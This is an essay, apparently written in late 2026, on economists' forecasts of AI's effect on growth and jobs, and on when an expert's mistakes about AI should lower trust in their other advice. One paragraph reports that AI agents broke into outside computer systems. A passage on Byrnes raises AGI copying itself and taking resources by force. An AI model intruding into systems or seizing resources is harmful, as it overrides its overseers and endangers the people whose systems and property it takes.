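Predicting AI's effect on growth falls within economists' field, unlike predicting its olympiad medals. The most discussed forecast of that effect comes from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who shared the 2024 Nobel memorial prize in economics. He expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. Some writers on advanced AI regard him as a great economist who reasons badly about AI.

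### How Acemoglu built his estimate

Acemoglu estimated the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the amount of output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and equipment. His method relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If an activity makes up 5% of the economy and its costs fall by 10%, the theorem implies that the whole economy becomes about 0.5% more productive. To apply this to AI, he multiplied four numbers:

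TFP gain = share of the economy AI could affect × share of that worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, economists who used the same formula in the same year.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
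| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

On Acemoglu's figures, AI affects 20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy and cuts costs in that part by 27% × 53.5%, or about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times as high, although none of their inputs is more than three times his. Multiplying four uncertain numbers gives an answer that is more uncertain than any of them.

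GDP can rise by more than total factor productivity, because firms also buy more equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. American GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, so he expects AI to add at most about half a year's ordinary growth.

In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu called the uncertainty huge and said that models might soon be able to do far more than the 4.6% of tasks in his estimate, or might revolutionise science and lead to new materials and products. His critics think his estimate should have included these possibilities. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that his paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the largest potential effects, especially faster research, which might double productivity growth.

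The economist Joshua Gans had already disputed the small cost saving in 2023. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson had argued in a book that AI would mostly replace people at things they already do well, so firms would get "so-so automation" like a bad self-checkout till. Gans replied in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that AI tools had raised some programmers' productivity by as much as 50%. He added that reorganising a business around AI is hard, so firms do it only where the gain is large. This partly supports Acemoglu, because if only large gains justify reorganising, only a small share of tasks is worth automating.

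Better models would also change the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much newer models helped people with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, projected the trend forward, and put an average productivity boost of 175.1% into his framework. Multiplying that by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% gives a gain of about 20% over ten years, thirty times his figure. But the calculation leaves out the share of those tasks worth automating, which Acemoglu puts at 23%. Including it lowers the gain to about 4.6%, still seven times his.

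Acemoglu has barely changed his view. In June 2026 he told Fortune that he expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55% and GDP by 1% to 1.5% over the decade, with about 5% of tasks automated profitably (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He argued that most studies of AI and productivity use easy, well-defined tasks, which are rare in real jobs. He said huge gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubted was near.

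### What Acemoglu said about the machines

Scott Alexander objected to a different claim. In a 2021 Washington Post article, Acemoglu wrote that AI was already harming workers and democracy, and that people should "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that present harm is no evidence against future harm, just as hurricanes caused by climate change now are no evidence that it cannot cause famines in 2100. He found no other argument against fearing superintelligence in the article, which surprised him because he remembered Acemoglu's economics papers as careful and full of sober statistics.

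Alexander also followed the article's links on jobs. Acemoglu had cited his own paper showing that firms adopting AI hire fewer people, but the same paper found no detectable effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Alexander thought AI would probably cause unemployment or underemployment "sometime soon". Five years later, national figures show no large effect of that kind.

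The 2021 article also said that AI's abilities did not involve "anything close to true reasoning". But in August 2026 Acemoglu said that only people with their heads in the sand could still call AI a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings together plausible text without understanding it. *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he accepted that the models were making genuine advances in comprehension, coding and science, and praised their mathematical proofs. He added, however, that they needed "detailed babysitting" and that there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding.

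Acemoglu has also become more worried about AI systems that act against people's wishes. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects a debate from October, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Acemoglu suspected that the companies were building "distorted intelligence", brittle systems that malfunction more as people demand more of them. As Gans describes it, Acemoglu's remedy was to confine AI to safe domains and treat it more like a man-made pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans thought this would stifle experimentation, and pointed out that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, which is what AI safety researchers have traditionally feared. Acemoglu still rejects the word "superintelligence", but his proposal treats AI as a serious danger.

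### Four habits that may mislead economists

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of advanced AI, argues that economics courses teach four habits that make it harder to imagine artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses the term to mean a system that can do what ambitious adults do, such as found companies, carry out research and learn new skills. He accepts that no such system exists yet.

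Economists divide the inputs to production into labour and capital, and they count AI as capital because it is not human. Their intuitions about capital come from things like injection-moulding machines, which do not look for new work or start rival firms. AGI would do both, so in many ways it would behave more like labour.

Economists also expect markets to settle at a price. Byrnes objects by combining two ideas that economists accept. A growing population does not run out of work, because people keep finding new things to do, and products get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Both would apply to AGI, so making more of it would lower its cost without exhausting demand. Its price would never settle, and AI systems would keep building more AI systems. Humanity grew from a few thousand people to eight billion in a similar way, but AI could copy itself far faster.

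A third habit is using GDP growth to measure change. If a new technology is cheap and regulation keeps everything else expensive, it could transform daily life without raising GDP much. The last is assuming that people get rich by trading. Textbooks prove that trade is better than isolation, but Byrnes points out that "killing people and taking their stuff" is sometimes more profitable than trade. People who know the history of colonialism would ask what a smarter species wanted and who had the weapons, but he thinks economics students learn to stop asking these questions.

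Byrnes applied the argument to Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, which assumes that no technique far beyond today's language models will appear within ten years. He thought the assumption might turn out to be correct, but that a paper that relies on it should state it at the start.

Economists and others who replied to Byrnes were divided. An economics professor said that colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. Another commenter answered the point about prices by saying that a market can be in balance today and have a different price next year, and that economists model growth all the time. The commenter also thought that electricity, chips and other scarce inputs would slow the feedback loop, and that if AI transformed many industries, the change would appear in GDP. Byrnes replied that AGI would design its way around shortages. Both may be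 right, since a shortage of power stations could delay an explosion for years without preventing it.

Several commenters doubted that economics was to blame, because academics in most fields dismiss AGI. Byrnes agreed that computer scientists and neuroscientists make similar mistakes. Not all economists dismiss AGI, either. Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, for example, have modelled an economy in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

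### Same odds on AI, different forecasts for the economy

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They asked each respondent how likely three scenarios for 2030 were. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

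The combined odds in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study. The growth figures are medians for annual US economic growth.

| Group | Odds of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | Growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
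| AI specialists | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists expected about as much from the technology as the specialists did, but they forecast growth barely above the recent 2.4%. They wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and they also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Even so, eight of nine official and private forecasts for the same years were lower, mostly around 2%.

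The results give Byrnes some support. When told to assume that machines outperform people at most things, the median economist raised their forecast of annual growth by less than a percentage point. But the superforecasters and the public did much the same, so an economics degree is unlikely to be the main cause. The survey also displayed historical growth figures prominently, which may have kept everyone's forecasts close to past rates.

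The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree about the AI and not about the economics. To test this, Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probabilities for growth to 2030 and divided the variance into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
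| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists about AI's effects accounts for roughly fifty times as much of the spread as disagreement about its capabilities. They disagree even more about labour force participation by 2050, where disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about capabilities for 0.2%.

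The 0.3% depends on how much economists think rapid AI would raise growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance or more, and a quarter gave it 6.7% or less. Because they expected it to add less than one point to growth, that 13-point gap in probability changes a growth forecast by only about a tenth of a point. If they had expected growth of 15% a year in the rapid scenario, the same gap would move the forecast by about 1.7 points, and disagreement about AI capabilities would matter a great deal. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues right about economists.

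The study has other weaknesses. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so a disagreement about which will happen counts as a disagreement about AI's effects. That probably matters little, because economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points. Two people who chose the same scenario may also have imagined different technology, for instance AI with or without good robots. And only two of the 69 economists were in the group the researchers classed as famous, so the survey is weak evidence of what Acemoglu's most prominent peers think.

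Some economists accept the specialists' view of AI but not their view of growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of annual growth of 10% to 15%. The disagreement also doesn't divide neatly by profession. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs puts Acemoglu in a camp called "the patient" with two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

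### What the economy shows in late 2026

The US economy was still growing in late 2026. Government statisticians raised their first estimate of third-quarter GDP, and macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November expected growth to continue, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by economists at the Federal Reserve, describes a sharp rise in investment in data centres and the chips inside them. Building a data centre adds to GDP right away, whether or not anyone uses it well, so the boom is not evidence against Acemoglu's estimate of what people gain by using AI.

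Economists disagree about what the figures for output per hour show. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, noted that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but he preferred a measure that adjusts for how hard people and machines are worked, which grew only 0.2% in a year. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimated growth of about 2.7% for 2025, nearly double the ten-year average, and credited AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that he also co-founded an AI consulting firm. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had seen no gains from AI in the national figures, but concluded in March 2026 that they had begun to appear.

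The Federal Reserve review is closer to Frey's reading. Carollo and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on productivity still appears small, and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. They found small and mixed effects on jobs, mainly among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues had reported a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Researchers in Denmark found similar declines but could not link them to whether firms had adopted AI.

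Some confident forecasts about jobs have not come true. In 2023 Gans expected a fairly rapid decline in remote customer-service work, and said he did not disagree with Acemoglu and Johnson about it. Acemoglu himself said in August 2026 that customer-service employment had barely changed. In 2025 Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years, and that could still happen.

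### Why 2030 is still open

Hardly anyone expected a large effect by 2026, so the lack of one doesn't show whose forecast is best. Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ by about 0.6 percentage points of productivity growth a year. If other causes move productivity growth up or down by about one point in a typical year, it would take roughly eleven years of data to tell the two estimates apart with any confidence, so the ten years Acemoglu's estimate covers could end before it is clear which was closer.

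Bolder forecasts are easier to test. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three cases. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the extreme one, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, so a single year of such results would settle the disagreement.

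Slow results now are also compatible with large ones later. Brynjolfsson explains this with a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend time and money on retraining and reorganising. Official figures mostly do not count that work as output, so measured productivity stays flat or dips before it rises. American productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, and computers brought a burst of growth only in the late 1990s. Carollo and colleagues think it likely that AI will have large and lasting effects, and that most of the change in the labour market is still ahead. However, an economist could use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing figure, so it is persuasive only if they also say when productivity should rise.

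Total output could even fall for reasons unrelated to AI's usefulness. The macroeconomists whose answers Econbrowser describes did not expect a recession soon, but they thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next one. If that happened in 2029, the fall in GDP would seem to prove the sceptics right even if AI were making many firms more productive.

### Which views have failed and which have held

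Economists have been most clearly wrong about what AI systems can do. Acemoglu used to say that these systems do nothing close to reasoning. He no longer does, and the claim is no longer defensible now that AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians could not. Superforecasters also underestimated AI, so the mistake was not unique to economists. Acemoglu's 2021 argument for ignoring superintelligence was weak even at the time, however great the danger turns out to be.

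Economists have been right so far that a capable technology can take years to change national economic totals. Karger and colleagues' respondents were also right, at least for the first year of their forecast, to expect growth and unemployment to stay within the range of past experience. AI specialists who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics judged the technology better, but that did not make them better at predicting when it would show up in GDP.

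It is too early to tell whether Acemoglu's 0.66%, Moll and Imas's 4% to 5%, Amodei's 10% to 15% or Byrnes's explosion will prove right. Acemoglu's number looks less secure than it did in 2024, because it depends on what early models could do and he has hardly changed it since the models improved. He argues that firms outside coding have been slow to adopt them, and the evidence so far mostly supports him. A finance ministry that gave his economics less weight today would be doing so because of a forecast that has not yet failed.

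## Which mistakes show poor judgement in general?

Some other claims about AI have already failed, and the people who made them could have noticed. Since late 2022 anyone with an internet connection has been able to try a leading AI system, often for free. Companies published test scores for new models, and forecasters published predictions that anyone could check against the results. An economist who said in 2022 that language models would never do serious mathematics was ignorant of AI, like almost everyone else, but one who still said so in late 2026 had overlooked four years of public evidence on a subject they had chosen to speak about. Someone who won't spend an afternoon checking a claim about AI may also not spend the month it takes to check a claim about inflation.

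The strongest argument for a discount is that some mistakes about AI suggest poor judgement in general. Failing to foresee AI's progress in mathematics is weak evidence of poor judgement, because nearly everyone failed. But suppose that in late 2026 only 5% of people with good general judgement still denied the progress, compared with 30% of people with poor judgement. If the finance ministry had thought the economist equally likely to have good or poor judgement, the denial should lower the chance of good judgement from 50% to 14%. The 5% and 30% are invented, but the real gap should be wide, because most sensible people who looked had noticed the progress by then.

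The weak point in the argument is that a stubborn mistake can have a cause specific to one subject. An economist who despises AI companies, or has built a reputation on doubting them, may reason badly about AI but well about interest rates. An expert may also have good reasons to distrust a particular measurement. Luu, who reviewed the AI critic Ed Zitron's predictions, thinks many widely cited AI tests are flawed but still recognises that the systems improved.

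### Mistakes and their causes

A mistake about AI should lower trust in the economist's inflation advice only if whatever caused it also affects their work on inflation. The table sorts the common causes by how likely they are to do so.

| Cause | Example | Likely effect on the inflation advice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The economist had never used a language model | Almost none |
| A wrong assumption that most informed people shared | Test scores will keep rising at the old, slower rate | Small, unless the assumption also concerns the economy |
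| Extreme confidence | The economist gave olympiad gold a 0.5% chance | Moderate |
| Refusal to revise | The economist repeats in 2026 that AI cannot do mathematics | Large, if they have defended failed inflation forecasts the same way |
| Misuse of evidence | The economist cites the one estimate that fits and ignores the rest | Large |

Experiments support the middle of the table better than the bottom. Overconfidence carries over modestly between tasks, and West and Stanovich found more of it in people who ignored feedback. The case for putting misuse of evidence last rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Economists choose among conflicting figures in almost everything they write, so a habit of choosing the convenient one has many chances to do harm. The ministry can also find misuse of evidence by checking sources today, instead of waiting years for a forecast to resolve.

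It is hard to tell whether an assumption shared by a whole profession shows poor judgement in general. If economists assume that AI will always be a tool under human control, the assumption could distort their forecasts of wages in 2040 without affecting their forecasts of next quarter's prices. The ministry would then have a reason to discount all economists' views on one subject, but no reason to prefer one economist to another.

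### Checking the reasoning as well as the result

Most people who score a pundit's predictions look only at what happened, but Luu also checked whether Zitron's reasons made sense. To avoid picking only failures, he had ChatGPT list predictions without favouring right or wrong ones. He then read the posts behind them and dropped any predictions that were impossible to score. The table shows three of the results.

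| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job | Gemini reached 750 million |
| Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no realistic buyer | It sold for $60 billion |

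Luu stresses that someone could reason well and still have the same record, or be right every time by luck. So he looked at why Zitron had concluded that Meta was pushing AI because it had run out of ways to grow. Zitron cited a fall in Facebook's monthly users, as estimated by an outside web traffic company. Luu found that most other estimates, and Meta's own figures, showed usage rising. Even a real fall would not have shown that Meta had run out of ways to grow, since its revenue rose 22% that year.

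The claims also conflict with each other. Zitron said that Google was forcing AI into all its products out of desperation, but also that it could not possibly find 500 million users for its AI. A reader pointed out to Luu that a company willing to force AI into all its products could easily reach that many users. The journalist Timothy B. Lee examined a spreadsheet that Zitron had used to estimate Anthropic's revenue and found that it left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two autumn months as one.

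These are errors in analysing company finances, which is a large part of what Zitron writes about. A reader deciding whether to trust his next article on a company's accounts can consider them without assuming that skill in judging AI carries over to other subjects.

A critic on Reddit listed as a mistake Zitron's forecast that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. The forecast was therefore not wrong, but Luu gave Zitron no credit for it, because a company that loses money must do one or the other.

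It is important to leave safe predictions out of a Brier score, because enough of them can make almost any forecaster look good. Suppose a commentator makes 95 predictions that could hardly fail, gives each a 99.9% chance, and is right every time. The commentator then makes five interesting predictions with the same confidence and gets them all wrong. The average score is about 0.05, which looks excellent because 0 is perfect, even though the commentator was wrong every time a forecast would have been useful.

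Zitron's early doubts had better support. The Argument's April 2026 article *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* says that companies in 2024 were reporting almost no effect from AI on their revenue, and that its writer had also thought a crash was plausible. AI companies were betting that their models would improve a great deal, and they could have lost that bet. Zitron wrote in summer 2024 that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". The models then improved quickly and got much cheaper to run, and businesses began paying for them.

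His conclusion stayed the same while his argument for it changed. According to The Argument, he argued in 2024 and 2025 that businesses weren't using AI, but by 2026 he was mostly alleging that the companies had invented their revenue. Experts can legitimately find new reasons for an old view, but if each reason fails and they remain just as confident, their view probably didn't depend on those reasons.

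Zitron also stopped giving dates, writing that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time". Luu found that most of his forecasts after November 2025 either could not be proved wrong or were not yet due. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, a commentary on Luu's review, notes that when *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron about his failed predictions, he replied that he had learned a lot in two years. Luu acknowledges that Zitron could still be right that some AI company will fail.

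Optimists make the same mistakes. Luu, who had earlier reviewed well-known futurists, considers Zitron's reasoning about average for that group. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor famous for predicting rapid technological change, forecast in 2001 that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011. Kurzweil's admirers say 86% of his predictions were accurate, but Luu puts the figure at 7% for the same predictions.

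The biologist Paul Ehrlich shows that a serious and lasting fault in one subject, such as a refusal to revise, can leave an expert's work in another intact. He said in 1971 that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. In 2015, long after the mass famines he had predicted failed to arrive, he said that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". Yet his research on how butterflies and plants evolve in response to each other was highly influential, and in 1990 he shared the Crafoord Prize, one of the top awards in ecology. His work on butterflies faced tests that he and his colleagues accepted, but his population forecasts faced no such tests. He is only one person, which makes him weak evidence about experts in general.

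### Changing one's mind

On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews leading AI researchers, said his AI forecasts had been too cautious. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was once even more cautious, giving a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast.

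Nobody can score Patel's old forecast or his new one yet, but he concedes that AI progressed faster than he had expected, especially on problems where a computer can check the answer. He stated his old view, gave the new one with a date, and explained what changed his mind.

Patel also kept the part of his earlier view that the evidence had not undermined. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalled arguing for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack some basic abilities to learn. He still thinks that anyone who expects a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work is "totally wrong". Acemoglu has also revised only part of his view. After years of denying that AI could reason, he recently praised its mathematical proofs, but his growth estimate has hardly changed.

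A change of mind can be an overreaction, so it doesn't prove good judgement. Patel's expected date moved by several years in about three months. Patel reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on his podcast that month, still had a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel's spring forecast now looks too slow, but if progress stalls, his November essay may look just as wrong for being hasty.

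The ministry can learn more from a series of revisions than from one. Someone who uses evidence well should not be able to predict whether their next revision will be up or down. If an economist gives an event a 40% chance and expects to say 60% next month, the economist should say 60% now. An expert who has raised their estimate of AI's abilities five times in a row and never lowered it has probably raised it too little each time. The same check works on an economist's published inflation forecasts, which include many more revisions.

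### False in one thing

Critics disagree about whether Zitron's errors are deliberate. Juho Snellman, a programmer whom Luu quotes, first blamed incompetence, then deception because the errors lean the same way. Wishful thinking also produces one-sided errors, so the pattern does not prove intent. But the difference between lying and being mistaken matters to a jury, and it limits Crichton's maxim, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*.

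In *The Santissima Trinidad*, an 1822 case about captured cargo, Justice Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court applied the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" to witnesses who were wrong about facts they could hardly have been mistaken about. For example, a sailor may misremember when a ship left port, but he would know whether he was on board.

Later lawyers narrowed the rule that a witness who lies about one thing should be disbelieved about everything. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence in the early twentieth century, thought the rule worthless, partly because jurors are free to disbelieve a witness anyway. Most American courts, including the Ninth Circuit, now let jurors decide whether one lie discredits the rest of a witness's testimony. In *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007), a federal appeals court criticised an immigration judge for rejecting an asylum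 seeker's story without separating serious lies from innocent mistakes and trivial inconsistencies.

An expert can lie about the present, for example by claiming to have tested an AI system when they had not, though a sincere forecast is not a lie. If the ministry caught its economist in such a lie, it would have good reason to check every figure in the inflation memo.

Even then, the courtroom inference is stronger than the ministry's. A witness usually gives all their testimony in one case, so an interest in the result that led them to lie once could lead them to lie again. The economist who exaggerated about AI to sell a book may have nothing to gain by exaggerating about prices.

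### Linus Pauling and the hybrid question

Courts have a separate problem with honest experts who testify outside their field. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges should exclude such witnesses and can often recognise them from their credentials and track record. On this view, witnesses cannot avoid the problem by saying that they are not speaking as experts.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) gives the fullest account of why such testimony goes wrong. He defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against nuclear weapons. Pauling then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. When medical researchers tested this and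 found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

Ballantyne thinks subtler cases are far more common, because many questions, which he calls hybridized questions, need evidence or skills from several fields. For example, geologists, palaeontologists, climate scientists and oceanographers all study what killed the dinosaurs. An expert from only one of those fields who gives a confident answer is trespassing on the others, probably without noticing. He argues that people who realise they are doing this should become less confident unless they have a good defence.

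He examines three defences and finds that they rarely work. An expert might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most people would say of astrology, but outsiders are poor judges of that. Or they might say that their own field's evidence settles the matter, but then it would be odd for specialists to still disagree. The third defence is that general skills carry over, which is what an economist would probably say about AI.

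Ballantyne uses psychology research to test whether skills carry over from one subject to another. In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adapted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But the new task was very similar to the old one, and skills carry over less well as tasks become more different. Children selling snacks on Brazilian streets did sums in their heads that they could not do on paper in a classroom. In a study of how people interpret documents about a battle in the American Revolution, historians of America did best, other historians came next and school pupils did worst. Like the other historians, an economist judging AI may do better than the public but worse than a specialist.

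Ballantyne allows experts two honest ways to speak about hybrid questions. They can consult someone from the other field, or they can make a conditional claim. "If AI can do half of all office tasks by 2030, wages in these occupations will fall" is a statement in economics, and an economist can defend it without knowing whether AI will do so. The economist in 2022 could have said that the olympiad question was one for AI researchers.

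### Is trespassing a general fault?

Ballantyne's explanation of trespassing suggests that experts who fail to see their limits in other fields won't necessarily do so in their own. He relies on the Dunning-Kruger effect, named after two psychologists who found that people who know little about a subject are also bad at seeing how little they know, because both tasks need the same knowledge. Economists have that knowledge in economics. An economist's failure to notice their ignorance of AI is therefore a reason to doubt their views on vaccines or nuclear power, but a much weaker reason to doubt their views on inflation.

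Experts who trespass outside their field may even tend to be skilled within it. Ballantyne quotes Socrates's complaint that successful Athenian craftsmen, though good at their crafts, thought themselves wise about everything, and that this error "overshadowed the wisdom they had". Journalists also ask famous experts for opinions on all sorts of subjects and ignore obscure ones, so the people who trespass most in public will tend to be eminent in their own field. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, set out to measure how common trespassing is and whether wise or foolish people do more of it, which is the evidence needed to answer this question.

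One remark about AI in answer to an interviewer's question tells the ministry little about the economist's general judgement. But if the economist regularly makes confident claims about AI, epidemics and military strategy and never mentions consulting a specialist, the ministry would have reason to think they do not look for the limits of their knowledge. That habit could weaken the inflation memo wherever it covers a subject they don't know well, such as energy markets.

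DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, instead argues that trespassing is an abuse of expert authority, because it ignores how vulnerable non-experts are to being misled. An economist who speculates about AI to friends does no harm, but one who does so as a government adviser invites people to trust a judgement that the title does not support. On this account, the fault is in how the expert treats an audience, which is more a matter of character than of skill at forecasting.

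Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers accept. But a good outsider must also know whom to defer to and how cautiously to disagree, which usually takes long experience in the field. An economist reading about AI in 2022 could have understood the papers and still not known whether to take the most optimistic researchers seriously. The ministry faces the same difficulty when it decides whom to believe about AI. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, outsiders who try to judge between disagreeing experts are doing something very close to trespassing themselves.

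A simpler objection is that fields overlap. A central-bank economist who spots an error in a commercial bank's accounts has crossed into accountancy, but their work requires them to read accounts, so nobody should be surprised if they are right. The test is whether the economist's training covers the particular claim. It covers much of what determines how fast firms will adopt AI, but almost nothing of what determines whether the next model will prove theorems.

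The economics writer Noah Smith attacked the idea of epistemic trespassing in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asking who decides where the boundaries lie. He argues that communities of experts mostly certify each other and sometimes "squat", claiming territory without the knowledge to justify it. One of his examples is a school of macroeconomists who won Nobel prizes for models that, in his view, bore little resemblance to reality and led to bad advice in the financial crisis. A ministry that ignores outsiders on inflation may be protecting economists like these.

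Smith also lists outsiders who helped, including the mathematician John von Neumann, who made important contributions to economics, and the writer Zeynep Tufekci, who argued for masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when health authorities were advising against them. He cites a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make safety gear more comfortable, and each group had more original ideas for the other fields than for its own. Originality is most useful when someone can test the ideas and throw away the bad ones, but the ministry has to act on an inflation forecast before it knows whether the forecast is right. The study is therefore a better reason to invite outsiders to a discussion than to rely on their forecasts.

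### When AI researchers trespass

Predicting how AI will affect jobs and growth requires knowing what AI systems will be able to do, which is AI researchers' subject, and how firms, workers and regulators will respond, which is closer to economists' subject. AI researchers who forecast unemployment are therefore going outside their expertise as much as economists who forecast whether AI will win olympiad medals.

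The best-known example is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists. He told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, although its radiology department was using more than 250 AI models. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

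In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) similarly separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Hinton was right that software would become good at reading scans. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors, and hospitals need someone to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. A health economist would have asked about these things at once, and knowledge of neural networks does not help much with them.

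Hinton's radiology forecast is a fairly good reason to doubt his forecasts of which jobs will disappear, but a poor reason to doubt him on how neural networks learn. His phrase "completely obvious" lowers his credibility slightly more, because it was far too confident for a question about hospitals. A medical student who followed his advice in 2016 would have turned away from a speciality that was still short of staff nine years later.

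## How do you avoid rewarding people for agreeing with you?

People with any view of AI can agree that Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong, because hospitals kept hiring them. But many complaints about an expert's judgement concern claims that haven't been tested yet. Suppose an official at the finance ministry expects AI to bring explosive economic growth by 2035, and the ministry's economist doesn't. The official calls this poor judgement on AI and gives the economist's inflation advice less weight, though the only evidence of poor judgement is that the economist disagrees with the official.

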